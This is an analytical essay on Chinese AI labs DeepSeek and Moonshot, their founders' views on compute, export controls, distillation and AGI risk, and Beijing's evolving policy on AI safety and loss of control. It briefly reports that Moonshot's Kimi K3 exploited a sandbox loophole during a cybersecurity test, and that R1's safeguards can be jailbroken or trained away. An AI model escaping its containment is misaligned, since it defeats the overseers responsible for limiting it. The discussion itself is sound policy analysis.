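In 2024 Liang said that the real gap between China and the United States was the difference between originality and imitation, rather than one or two years. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for others to produce better technology and then making money from applications, and he thought China should now contribute something itself. His example was DeepSeek's new attention design, which began as a young researcher's idea and took a team months to get working. The design used only 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the common one.

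He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed perhaps four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and getting less out of their training data doubled it again. Having fewer chips adds to this disadvantage. In the Waves interview, which ChinaTalk published, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

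In 2024 Liang said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and organisation, but definitely not capital. By 2026 he was telling investors that every difference with America, including talent and the quality of models, could be traced to compute, and that China was also investing much less capital. He may have changed his mind as models grew, but he was also asking for money to buy chips.

Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is fewer than the 50,000 or more that the analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024. He wanted to buy as many more as he could at a reasonable price, and said that spending the whole funding round within six months would be ideal but probably impossible.

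Liang said the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters (those used to process each token), while Chinese models have tens of billions. To train a model of the American size, he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000, or 8 per cent of the Huawei chips he would need. He therefore planned to do more experiments at the current size and later move up to perhaps 150 or 250 billion active parameters.

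Liang also put compute at about a twentieth of the American level and the delay at one to two years, which he hoped to reduce to three to six months. These estimates don't fit together neatly:

- He described the gap in chips as "four times plus two years". The fourfold part compares Huawei's 950 with the GB300, but the two years run from the older GB200.
- He said there was almost no gap in people, and then that Chinese researchers were weaker overall because they could run fewer experiments.
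- He said that sales to businesses depended on demand and not compute, but also that reaching several hundred million dollars depended partly on getting more chips.

Some of this may be transcription error, and some of the figures measure different things. The estimate of one to two years looks too pessimistic for public models by the end of 2026. In Raschka's comparison, Moonshot's best model was about three months behind, already within Liang's target. Liang may have been thinking of model size, or of models that American labs hadn't released.

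### What Yang and his peers expect

Yang has shown less interest in a national contest. He told Tencent News in 2024 that Moonshot didn't want to be "China's" anything, because a company confined to one protected market could not succeed at AGI in the long run. He wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's approach to business. In the Overseas Unicorn interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said he thought the top companies might still dominate in five years, but that AGI would be a commodity like electricity in fifty years.

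His 2026 remarks to China Daily suggest he now expects that future sooner. He said that once models are about equally good, success will depend on how quickly a company can build "token factories", which depend on computing infrastructure and the cost of energy. Liang similarly thinks models will end up differing mainly in cost, timing and user experience, and that China will make the cheapest AI, as it does many other goods. Neither man explains how a country short of advanced chips would become the largest producer, though Liang is counting on Huawei to make more chips.

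At the AGI-Next panel in January 2026, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang said 20 per cent, and called that very optimistic. He estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China (Liang's figure was twenty), and said American labs used much of it on the next generation of models. His own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery demands.

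Yao Shunyu thought the probability was "quite high", because China quickly reproduces whatever others discover and often improves on it. But he set demanding conditions: better chip-making machines, a stronger business market and more people willing to take risks on new ideas. Tang gave no number. He acknowledged a gap in research but was encouraged by younger researchers who take risks. Yang was not on the panel.

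### Export controls and distillation

The US has since made chips harder to get. Overseas data centres had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

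DeepSeek may suffer less, since Liang says it has built all its own computing clusters. He also told investors that his larger Chinese competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. He thinks the controls will eventually backfire because they force all Chinese companies to get domestic chips working, which few would bother to do if they could buy Nvidia's freely. He expected the software problems to be solved within a year, leaving Huawei's limited output as the main obstacle.

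American companies also accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek replied in September 2025, in the supplement to its R1 paper in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its training data contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

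Even if the accusations are true, the Chinese models are more than copies. A model's answers reveal little about its design, so distillation would not explain DeepSeek's attention design or the new way of connecting a model's layers that Elon Musk praised Moonshot for. But Liang told investors that data is worth almost half of a model. If some of that data came from American models, Chinese labs still partly depend on others going first, which Liang said in 2024 he wanted to change.

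## What do they say about danger, and how do their aims differ from the state's?

Liang and Yang have said very little about the dangers of AGI, and hardly anything about what they would do to prevent them. The clearest Chinese warnings have come from a DeepSeek researcher and, since the summer of 2026, from the Communist Party's leader and theory journal. But the state still mostly wants AI for its economic uses, whereas Liang thinks AGI is worth building for its own sake.

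### Liang's silence

In 2024 ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", and not safety or the stakes for humanity. Two years later it noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's long meeting with investors, and wondered whether he was less worried than others about the consequences of a race.

That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liang was raising money and the investors had other worries, above all whether DeepSeek could train models on Chinese chips. Waves didn't ask him about danger in 2024 either. He has also put his name to at least one warning. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a recent DeepSeek paper with Liang among its authors calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", though that could refer to reliability rather than catastrophe.

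Still, Liang did more than answer questions. He talked at length about prices, robots and staff morale, and described models that build their own successors, but he mentioned no checks on them. So danger probably had little influence on the plan he presented, whatever he thinks privately. As Thorbecke notes, Anthropic did raise existential dangers with investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. However, a prospectus has to disclose risks, unlike a private pitch.

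### Yang's answers

In February 2024, Tencent News asked Yang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had repeatedly called for more attention to AI safety. Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how capable the technology would become, but did not comment on the danger itself.

The interviewer then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he ran the dominant AI company. He thought it was too early to say, but promised to cooperate with others in society and to put more safety measures into Moonshot's models. Asked what he would least like to see from AGI, he named nothing and said he was optimistic. That November he told reporters that AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it, which suggests he worried little about who would control it.

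In the Overseas Unicorn interview, which ChinaTalk translated, Yang said that alignment, or training a model to behave as its makers intend, also follows a scaling law, so it can be solved with the right data. He also said that a model that almost never made things up wouldn't need to be interpretable, because all its output would be correct.

This is a reasonable view of a search tool but a poor one of an agent, which acts as well as answers. An agent can exploit a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, without making a false statement. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited such a loophole during a cybersecurity test, according to the American firm Frontier Security, which Thorbecke cites.

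Yang has also acknowledged the larger danger, at least briefly. In a clip posted on 29 November 2026 in 新浪财经's *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在* (2026), he calls AI an amplifier of human civilisation and an enormous lever. When the host asks whether it could destroy civilisation, Yang replies that one can't say there is no risk. The caption breaks off there and gives no date for the interview, so it is hard to tell whether his view has changed since 2024.

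### DeepSeek's warning at Wuzhen

Victor Chen, a DeepSeek researcher, gave the fullest warning from either company at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* has his remarks in English. He expected a "honeymoon" of three to five years, in which people working with AI achieve more than either could alone. During that time, he said, companies should spread the technology as widely as possible. In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace workers, and companies should act as whistleblowers and tell the public which jobs would go first. After ten to twenty years, it might replace most jobs and shake the social order. Companies should then be "guardians of humanity" and at a minimum protect human safety.

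Chen rejected the comforting comparison with the Industrial Revolution. People invented tools then, he said, but now they are inventing intelligence itself, which could become smarter than humans and a subject in society. He didn't think anyone could really slow this down, because some company would always carry on. He called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society. (The transcript also credits him with a hopeful passage about empowering ordinary people, but it continues an argument by the game developer Feng Ji and is probably Feng's.)

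Most of this is about unemployment. Chen didn't explain how AI might threaten human safety, or what a guardian would do. The role is especially difficult for DeepSeek because it publishes its models' weights, and it can't then recall them or see what people do with them. Liang's policy of restraint doesn't help much either. Chen argued that a company makes excess profits from AI by capturing the value of the labour it replaces. If DeepSeek charges less, its customers keep more of that value, but the workers still lose their jobs.

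### Commitments and testing

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. MiniMax joined later, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

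In December 2024 DeepSeek and Zhipu were among seventeen companies that signed commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to test their models for serious dangers, protect their systems and be open about what their models can and can't do. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments include no equivalent promise to stop.

DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 in its 2025 *Nature* paper, eight months after releasing the model. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and said a separate filter made its own service safer. It also admitted that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. Anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without DeepSeek's filter and train away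 the model's built-in protections.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This suits open weights better than refusal training, because a model trained to refuse a request still has the relevant knowledge, and a little further training can often bring it out. If the model never learned the material, a user has to find it and teach it to the model, which takes more work.

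The filtering modestly reduced the model's score on a hacking test, from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. But Moonshot deliberately accepted a lower score, which is better evidence of concern about misuse than anything Yang said in 2024.

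### What the state wants from AI

China's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued this "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets, which measure how widely people use AI, with models no more intelligent than today's.

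The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this policy. In a passage that Yang Jianlei (杨建磊) quotes in the Party periodical *Hongqi Wengao*, the plan calls for expanding AI Plus to support the economy, society and government, and for a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. In his own commentary, he describes AI as ultimately a new production tool. He says that people don't really want another "mind" independent of themselves, and that talk of AI as a kind of subject is a myth that could lead to strategic mistakes. Seven months earlier, Chen had told the Wuzhen audience nearly the opposite.

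The second theme is self-reliance in AI, which Xi Jinping called for at a Politburo study session in April 2025, along with mastery of advanced chips and basic software and a strong focus on applications. Yang Jianlei complains that China still depends on others for the best training chips and has grown used to following foreign innovation. Liang said much the same about imitation in 2024. But Yang Jianlei expects factories and other users to drive progress and hopes China can escape the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity, while Liang wants to buy every chip he can get at a reasonable price.

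The official language on danger has changed most. At the 2025 Politburo session, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and asked for early warnings and emergency responses. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published that July, China called for risk testing and common standards and promised to share AI with developing countries. In his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi specifically mentioned "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI alone. She reads it as the risk of AI systems misbehaving, but thinks it isn't yet clear whether China's leaders share international AI safety researchers' worries about alignment. A Party journal essay from the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, to include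 preserving people's own judgment and power.

Later texts come closer to those researchers' worries. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about. That month the government released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which refers to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the possibility that it could exceed human control. The first version, in 2024, had already warned that AI might become uncontrollable.

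In November Qing Yuan (青原) went further in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. He wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Neither Liang nor Yang is on record giving so strong a warning.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group plausibly explains the change in DigiChina's forum by saying that Chinese leaders regarded the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and can't now that those models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether the new concern is opportunistic, since it also helps China's case for leadership abroad. Beijing still sees proposals to slow AI development as attempts to hold China back, Thorbecke writes, and has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering".

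### Where the founders and the state meet

| | Liang and Yang | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | AGI; for Yang, also a product that everyone uses | Higher productivity, better public services and government |
| Measure of success | For Liang, a model that can learn a job or build its successor; Yang has no fixed endpoint | Wide use, and less dependence on foreign technology |
| Risk | Brief answers, with few details | Social order, misuse and loss of control |
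| Openness | Publish the weights | Support for open source, with possible limits on access from abroad |

In practice, the founders' aims differ less from the state's than they seem to. Liang told Waves in 2024 that a company's work is valid as long as its ultimate goal is to make society more efficient (ChinaTalk's translation), and an official in charge of AI Plus could agree with that. Liang also expects AGI to make almost any application easy to build, so for now the state can get what it wants from his models without sharing his goal.

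DeepSeek and the government have moved closer since the company became famous. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report. The official account does not include what Liang said. In 2026 the national AI fund became one of DeepSeek's investors. Liang told the other investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips mainly to support domestic hardware. ChinaTalk noted that he used phrases like "historic mission" when he discussed the chip shortage.

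He doesn't sound like he is running a state project, though. He also told the investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given the Party's power over any private company, and suggests he wanted to reassure investors about how he would handle their money. Similarly, Yang didn't want Moonshot to be "China's" anything, but after the release of Kimi K3, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, counted the model as a member of the "China team".

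The founders and the state could come into conflict over openness. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Xi's speech kept China committed to open source, because free models encourage other countries to depend on Chinese technology. But in DigiChina's forum she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models. Zhipu's Tang Jie argued publicly at the time that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

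Tang has a point, since outsiders can find faults that a company misses. But openness also helps attackers, which is why Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data, and Qing Yuan complains that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce fake content. If Beijing does impose limits, Liang will have to choose between staying open, as he promised, and keeping good relations with the government, and he probably won't be free to stay open.

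### Is Beijing itself pursuing AGI?

According to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), several experts long insisted that neither China's laboratories nor its government was "AGI-pilled". They were wrong about Liang at least, but they have a better case about the government. Its AI Plus initiative sets targets for adoption but none for general intelligence, and Xi told the Politburo to focus on applications.

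The distribution of chips also suggests that there is no secret crash programme. Liang said that Huawei had allotted more of its new chips to the big internet companies than to DeepSeek. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably have favoured DeepSeek, which talks mostly about AGI, unless it thought that ByteDance or Alibaba was more likely to succeed.

Others think Beijing wants AGI too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. Hannas and colleagues argue more carefully in their CSET study that China, under a state-led plan, is investing in large language models while also pursuing other routes to general AI, some modelled on the brain. If so, an analyst who looks only for an American-style race to build bigger models would miss much of China's effort.

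In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI, so both sides can cite the instruction. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is similarly ambiguous. DeepSeek puts AGI first, but a government interested only in chips and cheap models would also have good reasons to invest.

The *Qiushi* passage has not settled the dispute. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and some translate 智能爆发 as the looser "intelligence burst". Even if the passage shows that Beijing fears an intelligence explosion, it doesn't show that Beijing is trying to cause one. On present evidence,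 Beijing seems to support research towards AGI as one part of a much broader industrial policy, not as the main goal.

jacquesthibs also suggests that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This would explain much of the founders' calm. Someone who imagines AGI as an excellent employee will worry about jobs, while someone who expects a system that can outwit everyone will worry about control. It is less convincing as an account of what their companies are trying to build. Liang wants models that develop their own successors, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It isn't clear why such systems would stop at the human level.

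### Zhu Songchun's third position

Zhu Songchun, the Peking University scientist whose interview CSET translated, wants AGI but thinks the founders are taking the wrong approach, and he is less impressed by language models than Liang or Yang. He returned to China in 2020 after a long career in the United States and now heads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite, a more ambitious aim for the state than most official texts set out.

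Zhu explains his objection by comparing parrots with crows. A parrot can repeat sentences after hearing them many times but doesn't know what they refer to. Wild crows drop nuts on a road for cars to crack, and then learn to use a pedestrian crossing to collect the food safely. They work out causes from a few observations because they want to eat. Zhu calls the parrot's way "big data for small tasks" and wants AI to follow the crow, with little data and many tasks.

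Zhu therefore thinks a general AI needs its own values as well as skill. In his view, it must handle an unlimited range of tasks in a physical and social world, and must also set tasks for itself, using its values to decide what is worth doing. In 2024 his institute demonstrated Tong Tong, a virtual small child who tidies a room without being told to, for example by wiping up spilled milk. Zhu regards values as part of intelligence from the start, whereas Yang described alignment as a matter of finding the right data.

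The main argument against Zhu is that the language models he compares to parrots have done so well. According to Geopolitechs, Chen recalled at Wuzhen that ChatGPT often got primary-school arithmetic wrong when it first appeared, and that three years later AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhu's Tong Tong has done nothing comparable. Giving a machine its own values and letting it choose its own tasks could also make it harder to control, particularly if those values were slightly wrong.

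But others now share part of Zhu's criticism. In the same talk, Chen called current AI "jagged", brilliant at some hard problems and oddly bad at easy ones, and blamed this on models' parameters staying fixed after training. He wanted models that learn continually in realistic environments, with more senses and eventually bodies. Liang agrees about continual learning but would leave bodies until last. Chen and Liang still expect to reach AGI by improving language models, while Zhu thinks a machine needs a world to live in and reasons to act before it can understand what it is saying.
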